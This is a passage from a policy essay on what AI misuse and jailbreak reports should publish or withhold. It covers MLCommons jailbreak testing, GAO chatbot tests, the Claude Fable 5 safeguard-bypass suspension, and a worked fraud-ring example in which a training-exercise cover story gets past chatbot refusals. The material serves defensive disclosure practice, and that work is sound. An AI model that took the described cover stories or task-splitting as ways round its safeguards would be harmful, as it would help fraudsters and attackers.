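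Anthropic may have judged that the labs able to exploit the method already knew it. It notes that OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker of such attacks earlier in 2026. The chapter also supports a policy argument, and accusing named companies requires more evidence than describing anonymous fraudsters. But evidence of who did it and on what scale, such as Anthropic's count of over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, would have served that purpose. The steps of the method add little to the accusation, and under the timetable suggested earlier, Anthropic should have withheld them until the fix was working reliably.

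### Small labels that help readers

Some of the best choices in these reports take only a few words. Anthropic dates the server address used by the dating-app network to April 2026, so defenders know it was already about five months old. In another case, Anthropic lists the hashtags tracked by a company that profiled social media users, and warns that they are "not indicators of the actor". Without that warning, someone might treat everyone who used the hashtags as a suspect.

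In the dating-app case, Anthropic also explains how it chose which indicators to publish. It published those that belonged to the operator and were useful to the public. It sent the app publishers' identities and the details of how the apps got through store review directly to Apple and Google, because those companies can remove the apps. It gave readers an outline of the review trick so they could understand the case without the full details.

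An author can also rely on what others have published. Microsoft had already explained the method the Russian spies used to steal sign-ins, and in July 2026 it had covered the way they attacked hotel guests. Anthropic refers readers to those accounts, which saves space and avoids adding technical detail to what is already public.

### How GAO hid the results and altered the exhibits

GAO presents its results for the four chatbots under randomly assigned letters, so a reader can't tell which one suggested a drone attack on the electrical grid.

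The letters probably do little to protect the public, since all four platforms failed and someone looking for help could try any of them. But they do prevent an unfair comparison. The platforms didn't all face the same scenario, so a ranking would partly reflect which task each one got. The letters also keep a company's customers from finding out what went wrong there. GAO could partly fix this by letting each company publish its own result.

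GAO also had to show Congress how detailed the plans were without printing them. It re-created one platform's attack timeline with parts redacted, modified a picture of a simulated drone attack, and replaced a map of targets with a simulation. Readers can see what kind of material the chatbots produced, and the exhibits' titles disclose the changes so that nobody mistakes them for the originals. Re-creating a document is also safer than covering parts of the real one, because the dangerous text is never in the file.

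### The MLCommons rules

Maple and colleagues give the fullest account of their own redactions. They gave each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first directly and then with jailbreaks applied. They call the difference in the share of safe answers the Resilience Gap, and it averaged 7.57 percentage points. Three smaller models had a gap of about 21 points, though three is too few to say much about small models in general.

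Their rules divide the material as follows:

| Published | Published only as a pooled result for all eight models | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap | Results for each kind of harm | Results for each model by kind of harm or category of attack |
| How the scoring works, including the rubric and the rules for a violation | Results for each category of attack | Which specific attacks they used, and on which requests |
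| The measured error rates of the automated judges | | The altered prompts and the code |
| | | The judges' component models, prompts, settings and decision thresholds |

They keep the withheld evidence for auditors and trusted researchers to examine under controlled conditions. So far, one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

MLCommons keeps the attacks secret to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training their models on the test. Since it collects existing jailbreaks and doesn't invent new ones, much of the withheld material must already be available somewhere. For those attacks, protecting the test is the stronger reason for secrecy. Anyone who borrows these rules for a misuse report should note that this reason doesn't apply, because the report has no test to protect.

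#### The worst realistic harm

Maple and colleagues treat every publication decision as irreversible. They judge each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from it, rather than the harm they would typically expect. For each kind of harm, they consider how severe and widespread it could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content has a lawful use. They also ask how sophisticated the likely offenders are and whether they mainly lack information or materials.

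The most important question for disclosure is whether would-be attackers lack knowledge or materials. A published detail could be the one thing they need if they have the materials but don't know what to do with them, but it changes little if they already have the knowledge and can't get the materials.

| Kind of harm | Published now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | Pooled result | Pooled results only, probably for good |
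| Child sexual exploitation | Pooled result | Results for each model |
| Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, non-violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content | Pooled result | Results for each model |

Weapons and child sexual exploitation received equally close scrutiny, but the publication plans for them differed. The worst outcomes of indiscriminate weapons are catastrophic, hard to contain, and depend on specialised knowledge. A list of which models help most would direct an attacker to that knowledge. Material about child sexual exploitation has no lawful purpose, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would be valuable to the organisations that respond to this abuse. The publication decisions therefore had to take into account both the worst possible harm and who would use the results, which meant asking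 those users.

Pooling hides individual results only if the pool is large enough. Suppose two models gave unsafe answers 20% of the time on average. A company that knew its own model's figure was 5% could work out that its competitor's was 35%. With eight models in the pool, it could work out only the average of the other seven.

Pooling results also protects less when the models are open-weight, as all eight are, because anyone can download one and test it. Pooled results still save an attacker less work than a published ranking would, but an author shouldn't assume that nobody else can obtain an individual model's result.

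#### Why results for each model have to wait

A member organisation suggested that results this sensitive should be published only with margins of error, and Maple and colleagues adopted the condition. They can't yet meet it because the automated judges still make more mistakes than the target allows and classify each answer only as violating or not, with no measure of confidence. There are also only 24 original requests for each kind of harm.

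A rate measured on a small sample is imprecise. If a model gave unsafe answers to 6 of 24 requests, its measured rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 45%. Applying several jailbreaks to the same 24 requests produces more answers, but they aren't independent, because a request that is unusually easy to refuse will probably be easy to refuse in several forms.

A larger sample wouldn't correct mistakes by the judges. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 5% of the time. If a judge catches all of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers, it will report a rate of 14.5%, almost three times the true rate. This is plausible, since Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to call safe answers unsafe. A margin of error that allowed only for chance would make the wrong figure look reliable.

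A misuse report that says a named model helps with a particular crime can attract offenders to that model and damage its developer. If the claim is wrong, it does this harm with no benefit. The author should at least print how many requests she tested and how she decided that an answer was harmful.

MLCommons also notifies the companies whose products it tests and lets them decline publication under certain conditions. For these open-weight models, a company could decline only if its licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. MLCommons sent the preliminary results and the proposed rules to its working group and outside experts before publication, and it will reconsider the rules for the next version.

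### A fraud case, field by field

Suppose a fraud ring uses a chatbot to advertise flats that don't exist and collect deposits from would-be tenants. The chatbot refuses plainly fraudulent requests, so the ring claims to be training letting-agency staff to recognise scams.

An investigator at the company finds 31 accounts and bans them. In her samples, the chatbot refused 46 of 50 plainly fraudulent requests but only 12 of 50 requests that used the cover story. She also finds that the ring used another company's chatbot, where the cover story worked even more often.

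On 1 June she sends the full file to that company and the signs of the conduct to misuse teams at other developers. The same day, she publishes a short warning to tenants that lists the ring's websites, because people can avoid a fake letting agency before the chatbot is fixed. By 20 June both companies have changed their classifiers. She reruns the 50 cover-story requests, and the chatbot refuses 47. The fix also holds when she tries new wordings. She publishes her full report on 1 July.

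| Detail in her file | What she does with it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the scheme worked | Prints it | Tenants can recognise it |
| The ring's own record of 340 payments | Prints it as an unconfirmed figure | It shows the scale, but the ring may have exaggerated |
| Nine fake websites and when she last saw them | Prints them at once | People may still be paying deposits |
| Names on the bank accounts | Sends them privately to the banks and police | Some may belong to people whose identities the ring stole |
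| Messages from tenants | Sends them privately to the police | They contain personal information, and the police can contact the victims |
| The cover story | Generalises it | The type of excuse is well known, and nobody outside the companies needs the wording |
| The service that rented phone numbers to the ring | Prints "rented phone numbers" and sends the name privately to other developers | Naming the service would advertise it |
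| Signs that link the accounts | Delays them until 1 July | Other developers can search their records before the ring changes its habits |
| How many matching accounts trigger an alert | Sends it privately to other developers | The ring could stay just below the number |
| The order of the requests and the prompts | Sends them privately to the second company only | They are levels 4 and 5, and only that company needs them for a repair |
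| The refusal counts | Delays them until the fix holds | Before that, they would advertise that the cover story works |
| The name of the second company | Leaves it out | The company has responded, and naming it would mainly direct fraudsters to a weaker product |
| The change to the classifier | Generalises it | Readers need to know that it worked, but not what it looks for |

The public paragraph could read:

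> In May we banned 31 accounts that a fraud ring had opened with rented phone numbers. The ring advertised flats that did not exist and collected deposits from would-be tenants. Its own records list about 340 payments, which we could not confirm. It got help from our chatbot by claiming to train letting-agency staff to recognise scams. That claim did not fit its behaviour, since it pasted in messages from real tenants for translation and used the same tenancy agreement across many accounts. When the chatbot refused a request in one account, another account often made the same request that day. The chatbot refused 46 of 50 plainly fraudulent requests we sampled, but only 12 of 50 made under the cover story. After we changed our classifiers in June, it refused 47 of those 50. We list the ring's nine websites below, with the dates we last saw them. We have left out the prompts, the order of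 the requests and our alert thresholds. Misuse teams at other AI developers can write to the address below for more detail about the accounts.

This is level 3. Another developer can search for supposed training exercises that contain real customers' messages, and for a refused request that reappears in a different account. A fraudster learns that the company noticed these habits, but not how to phrase a request. The first sign should also stay useful for a fairly long time, because the ring has to get its victims' messages translated somewhere as long as it can't speak their languages.

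If the company couldn't fix the weakness, she would cut the refusal counts and the description of the cover story, and keep the rest. The signs make little sense without the cover story, so she would have to describe them more loosely, as a mismatch between what users said they were doing and what they pasted in. Other developers would still have the precise version.

### Common errors

A screenshot can reveal what the text leaves out. An author who has paraphrased a prompt may include a screenshot of the answer as proof and forget that the prompt is visible above it. The screenshot may also show the model's version, the titles of earlier conversations or part of a system message. Readers can sometimes recover blurred words, and a black box drawn over text in a PDF may leave the text underneath, where it can be copied. OpenAI includes pictures of a scammer's letter and a status report on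 victims, captioned as redacted by its investigators. Redaction works for names and account numbers, but for a prompt it is safer to retype a harmless part or, like GAO, to make a new exhibit.

Details scattered across a report can together reveal a method the author meant to withhold. The summary might name the class of technique, a case study might mention the tool, and an appendix might list the settings. Each detail might pass review by itself, especially if different people check the chapters.

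A report can also identify people without naming them. In one cyber case, Anthropic left out the names of two students it linked to an espionage group, but gave the province of their university and the name of their school within it. For one of them, it also named the companies where the student had interned and was applying for a job. A classmate could probably work out who that student is. Most readers would have learned as much from "two computing students, one of whom was looking for work in the security industry".

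To check whether a draft reveals too much, the author can give all of it, including captions and appendices, to a colleague who hasn't seen the file, and ask them to write down every step of the method they can infer and who they think was involved. If the answers are close to the truth, the author removes the fact that connects the others. The colleague should also read what other companies have published about the same group, which may include the missing step.

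A link can lead readers to the material a report withholds. An author may leave a jailbreak out of the text but follow good research practice and cite the forum post or code repository that contains it. Printing a distinctive phrase from the prompt, the title of a post or the name of a file can also expose the jailbreak, because readers can search for it. Links to evidence of the harm are usually fine. OpenAI, for instance, links to an archived copy of a fake consulting firm's website, which lets readers check the case and contains no bypass. For a jailbreak, the author can state the month it became public and send the link to the affected developers instead of printing it.

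Naming the weakest product can do more damage than describing the technique. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on copying the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best-protected public model. Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Anthropic withheld the other company's name but named its own older model. "An older Claude model" would have made the same point without directing people to a specific one. The other company's identity isn't very well hidden either, since few American companies have a model that fits the description.

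An author trying to avoid these errors may overcorrect and write, "Malicious actors used sophisticated techniques to circumvent our protections. We took swift action and have strengthened our safeguards." Readers can't use that. Anthropic comes close to this in its weapons chapter, where it describes how actors split up tasks and then adds that they "used other methods to circumvent our safeguards and access controls". The individual cases are clearer because they mention VPNs, rented servers and hidden purposes.

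Reviewers can easily miss vague wording because they mostly look for things to remove. To catch it, the author can ask a misuse investigator at another company, who hasn't seen the private version, what they would search for after reading the draft. If the answer is nothing, the author should add a sign of the misuse or a number. Readers should also be able to tell which safeguard changed, when it changed, and whether the original bypass still worked afterwards.

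## Checking what the redactions hide

An author who leaves out a detail may be protecting the public, a trade secret or someone's reputation, and readers can't tell which from the redaction alone. Suppose an AI company omits the order of the requests that got past its classifier. Publishing the order might have helped attackers, shown competitors how the classifier works, or shown customers how easily it failed. All three reasons can apply at once, and the company needs to give only the most respectable one. This also hurts honest authors, because readers who can't check a redaction may assume the worst.

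### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order over a safeguard bypass led Anthropic to take its most capable models offline, and the government published no evidence for its decision. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The company had repeatedly described models of this class as too dangerous for general release because of their hacking skill, so the safety of Fable's public release depended heavily on its safeguards.

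Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

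Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that queried Fable about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 p.m.

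The letter gave no details of a bypass. Reuters saw a copy, and Dawn published its story as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had based the order on the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, posted a fuller version of the government's case on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask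 its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had also reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor software flaws that were already known. It found that other public models could identify the same flaws without any bypass. But Anthropic wasn't certain that this demonstration was the government's evidence. In the version of the statement that Willison copied that night, the company wrote that it had reviewed "the report". It later changed this to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive".

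Anthropic showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who has criticised confidentiality agreements. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. She considered the requests ordinary defensive work and thought that trying to block them would only make the model less useful to defenders. More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although by her account her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

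On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fable returned on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. It added that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. According to Lutnick's letter ending the controls, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

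### What outsiders could judge

| Question | What the public evidence allowed by the end of June |
|---|---|
| Did someone get past a safeguard? | Yes. Anthropic and the government agreed on this, though not on how much it mattered. |
| Did the bypass give attackers anything new? | Partly. Anthropic published comparisons with other models, but nobody outside could test Fable while it was offline. |
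| Was Amazon's report the government's only evidence? | No answer. Axios reported that at least five other companies had also called officials. |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No answer. The two sides contradicted each other. |
| Did the new classifier work? | Only Anthropic's figure and its summary of what the government's testers thought. |

Even the full text of Amazon's paper wouldn't have settled whether the order was justified. The legal ground was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a test of the model's safeguards gives little evidence of who is trying to use it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The outlet behind that report couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White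 House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's first statement gave a milder picture of the test than the later accounts support. On 30 June Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which it hadn't mentioned before. This may not have mattered much, since every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris added that some of the flaws in Amazon's test were new ones the researchers had planted, whereas Anthropic's first statement mentioned only known flaws. This matters because a model may remember a known flaw from its training but has to find a planted one.

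The government could have published the number of flaws, how serious they were, how many were already public, and which other models could find them. None of these facts would have helped an attacker or required printing a prompt. The comparison with other models, which Anthropic later termed "capability gain" in its severity scale, was the main point in dispute. By 15 June, news outlets had printed the wording of the bypass, which an author would normally withhold, while the government's technical assessment was still secret.

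Congress also had trouble getting the evidence. On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and offered to discuss the answers in a classified meeting. On 3 August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) were still asking how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. That format is sensible for any such dispute, because the annex lets someone outside the agency compare the secret evidence with the public explanation.

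### A study that NIST did not publish

The missing evidence in the Fable case at least concerned a live product. The US standards agency NIST left a whole study of AI safeguards unpublished, reportedly for a reason unrelated to attackers.

In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, with company representatives present. The targets included Meta's open-weight Llama model and a tool for generating video avatars. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. Several people told WIRED that the team's report on the exercise stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden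 too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation rests on unofficial sources. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirmed that the report was never published and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from its date, January 2025.

The organisers later described the conference exercise in a short paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They explain how they chose the testers and set up the tasks, but identify the agency behind the exercise only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They do not give the number of bypasses.

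Withholding some of the report could have been justified, since nobody can fix the copies of Llama that people already have. But the testers also concluded that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use. Publishing that would have helped other testers without helping attackers. When an author withholds harmless findings along with dangerous ones, public safety can't be the whole explanation. Readers of any redacted report can ask whether the stated reason covers everything that is missing.

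People can't question what a report leaves out if they don't know the report exists. A public agency could fix this by announcing each test before it starts, along with the systems involved and the expected publication date. If the results didn't appear, journalists and legislators would know what to ask for. The agency could leave out a product's name if naming it might attract attackers.

### Listing what is missing

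The cheapest remedy is for the author to list what she withheld and why. A general sentence such as "we have omitted sensitive details" doesn't help, because it covers every possible motive. The reason should be attached to each item:

| What the author withheld | Reason | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the requests | Public safety | When the fix holds on every important model |
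| The classifier's alert threshold | Security of the safeguard | When the company replaces the classifier |
| The names of two customers | Privacy | Probably never |
| The cost of running the classifier | Trade secret | When competitors could no longer use the figure |

Readers can use the last column to see when a reason for withholding a detail no longer applies. If the company announces that the fix works everywhere and still won't release the order of the requests a year later, it needs to give a new reason for withholding it.

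California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact these documents only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

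The rule covers only the documents that SB 53 requires, so it doesn't make a company explain redactions in a voluntary report about a fraud ring. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason for a redaction, but a description of a classifier's failure may also contain a trade secret, so a company could often find a lawful ground for hiding an embarrassing fact. The duty to keep the unredacted originals is therefore more useful than the duty to explain redactions, because an investigator with the power to demand the originals could compare the missing text with the explanation.

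Authors who publish voluntarily can follow the same rule with almost no extra work, but they have to get the list right. A list can be wrong even when the author has no obvious reason to mislead. Anthropic's biology chapter, for example, named a virus after saying it would withhold the agents.

### Letting an outsider read the full text

A reader can't check a list without seeing the original, but a reviewer who is given the original can check it for the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports. Those reports are about whether a model might sabotage work or speed up AI research, rather than how users get past safeguards, but the same arrangement would suit a misuse report.

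For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts with and without the redactions, so it could see what the public version left out. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and discussed the redactions alongside its summary of the company's argument. Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report mostly represented its evidence clearly. Readers still don't know what the five passages contain, but they know how many there are and that someone outside the company has read them.

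A review is more convincing when the reviewer is willing to disagree. In May 2026 METR concluded that part of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. Anthropic supplied the survey questions, some results of its internal monitoring and an internal review of the report for an updated version of METR's review.

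The developer usually chooses the reviewer and decides what to show her. METR acknowledged after its 2025 pilot that its practices wouldn't work against a developer who tried to game the review. A reviewer who wants to be invited back also has a reason to soften her criticism. She can make her report more useful by stating who chose and paid her, which documents she read, and which requests the company refused. Most importantly, she can say whether the redacted passages would change a reader's conclusions, and whether the company's stated reason for redacting them applies to each one.

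The Fable case shows the risk of letting only one side choose the reviewer. Moussouris had helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic had picked her, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking said the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that hiring her had made the dispute worse. Her reading of the paper may have been accurate, but it couldn't settle an argument in which one side rejected her. Developers and governments would do better to agree on a few reviewers in advance, before either knows which side a review will favour.

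### Keeping the evidence and proving its date

A reviewer may not be available until months after publication, so the author has to keep the evidence, as MLCommons does with its attacks. A misuse investigator should store the transcripts, the exact model version, the safeguard settings at the time and the notes behind any figures. Some of this can disappear quickly. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. If an investigator doesn't save the relevant conversations within a company's retention period, no one may be able to check the case later.

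Keeping a file doesn't prove that nobody has edited it since. An author can solve this with a cryptographic hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that security staff use to identify malicious files. The steps are simple:

1. She finishes the full, unredacted report.
2. She runs it through a standard hash function, which turns it into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the report would produce a completely different string.
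3. She prints the string in the public version. Nobody can work back from it to the text.
4. When the reason for secrecy ends, she releases the full report. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the string she printed.

If the two match, the text is the one she had on the day she published the string. A researcher could use this to show that she found a bypass before the company announced it, unless her confidentiality agreement forbids even that.

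The method needs an extra step when the hidden text is short or predictable. Suppose the author hashes only a line naming the vulnerable model and the class of technique, in a standard format. With 50 models and 12 classes, there are only 600 possible lines, and an attacker can hash them all in a fraction of a second to see which one matches. Similarly, an attacker with a large collection of leaked jailbreaks can hash each one to see whether it matches a hidden prompt.

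To prevent this, the author adds a long string of random characters to the text before hashing it, and keeps both the string and the text secret. With 128 random bits, the attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each line, which no computer could do. The author later releases the string with the text so that others can check that they match the hash. If she wants to release some passages earlier than others, she can hash each passage separately with its own random string.

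Hashes would also have been useful in June 2026, even if nobody had published anything. Anthropic believed it had the report behind the order but wasn't sure. If the government had given Anthropic the hash of its own copy, the company could have checked within seconds whether both sides were arguing about the same document.

A hash proves very little else. The author may have hashed a false report, or left the worst facts out of both the full and public versions. She could also publish hashes of several versions and later reveal only the one that makes her look good, so she should publish a single hash for each document and say what it covers. A hash also doesn't force her to release the text, so it should come with a date, or a condition such as a completed fix, after which readers can fairly ask why she hasn't released it.

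### Who should decide

Often several parties know the same dangerous detail. After Amazon found the way past Fable's safeguards, Amazon, Anthropic, the government and Moussouris all knew how it worked. Amazon and the government didn't publish the method. Anthropic outlined it in its first statement, and Moussouris printed the wording, because both thought it was harmless. Anthropic's later tests support their judgement. But if they had been wrong, Amazon and the government would have protected nobody by withholding the method.

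Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, it happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it's a good idea. The more people there are, the more likely that at least one of them has badly underestimated the harm.

Suppose five parties have a detail that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. If any of them can publish it alone, the chance that someone makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% if only one party could publish. Giving each party a veto would nearly eliminate this mistake but make the opposite one more likely. If the detail were useful and each party had a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, someone would block it about 67% of the time.

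| Rule for five parties | Chance of publishing a harmful detail | Chance of withholding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any party can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 6% |
| Any party can veto | 0.03% | 67% |

These figures assume that the parties make their mistakes independently. In practice, they read the same evidence and talk to each other, so they may make the same mistakes, which would make a majority vote less reliable than the table suggests.

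Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be reluctant to act alone. They can share their reasoning with the others or accept a group decision. Someone who can't consult anyone should lower her estimate of the benefits, because others have the detail and haven't published it, which suggests she may be too optimistic.

That advice works less well when the others have something to hide. If four companies have kept quiet about a bypass that makes all of them look bad, their silence is weak evidence that publication is dangerous. A company in this position may also object every time, rather than err 20% of the time as assumed above. If it has a veto, the public never learns about the failure, however useful the information would be. If it is one of five voters and the other four judge honestly, the majority still publishes a useful detail about 82% of the time. An affected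 company therefore shouldn't have a veto, but it can and should have a say because it knows its own safeguards best.

Governments can have interests of their own. The administration that suspended Fable had already barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Sacks denied any connection, but outsiders couldn't check his claim because the government kept secret the evidence that might have shown the order was purely about security.

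The number of people who must agree to publishing a detail should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An author can decide alone to report that a bypass occurred, or to name a well-known class of technique, provided she doesn't point readers to a product that is still vulnerable. Before publishing the signs of misuse, she should consult the affected developers and give them a fixed time to object to specific passages, with reasons. A method or a working prompt should stay private unless a majority of a small group agrees to release it, and everyone in that group should have read the full file and have no stake in the company. If the material concerns possible mass-casualty weapons, any one of the independent experts reviewing the draft should be able to delay publication until a set review date.

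If the reviewers overrule a developer's objection to a passage, the author can print the objection next to the passage. If they uphold the objection, the passage goes on the list of omissions, with the reason and the date of the next review.
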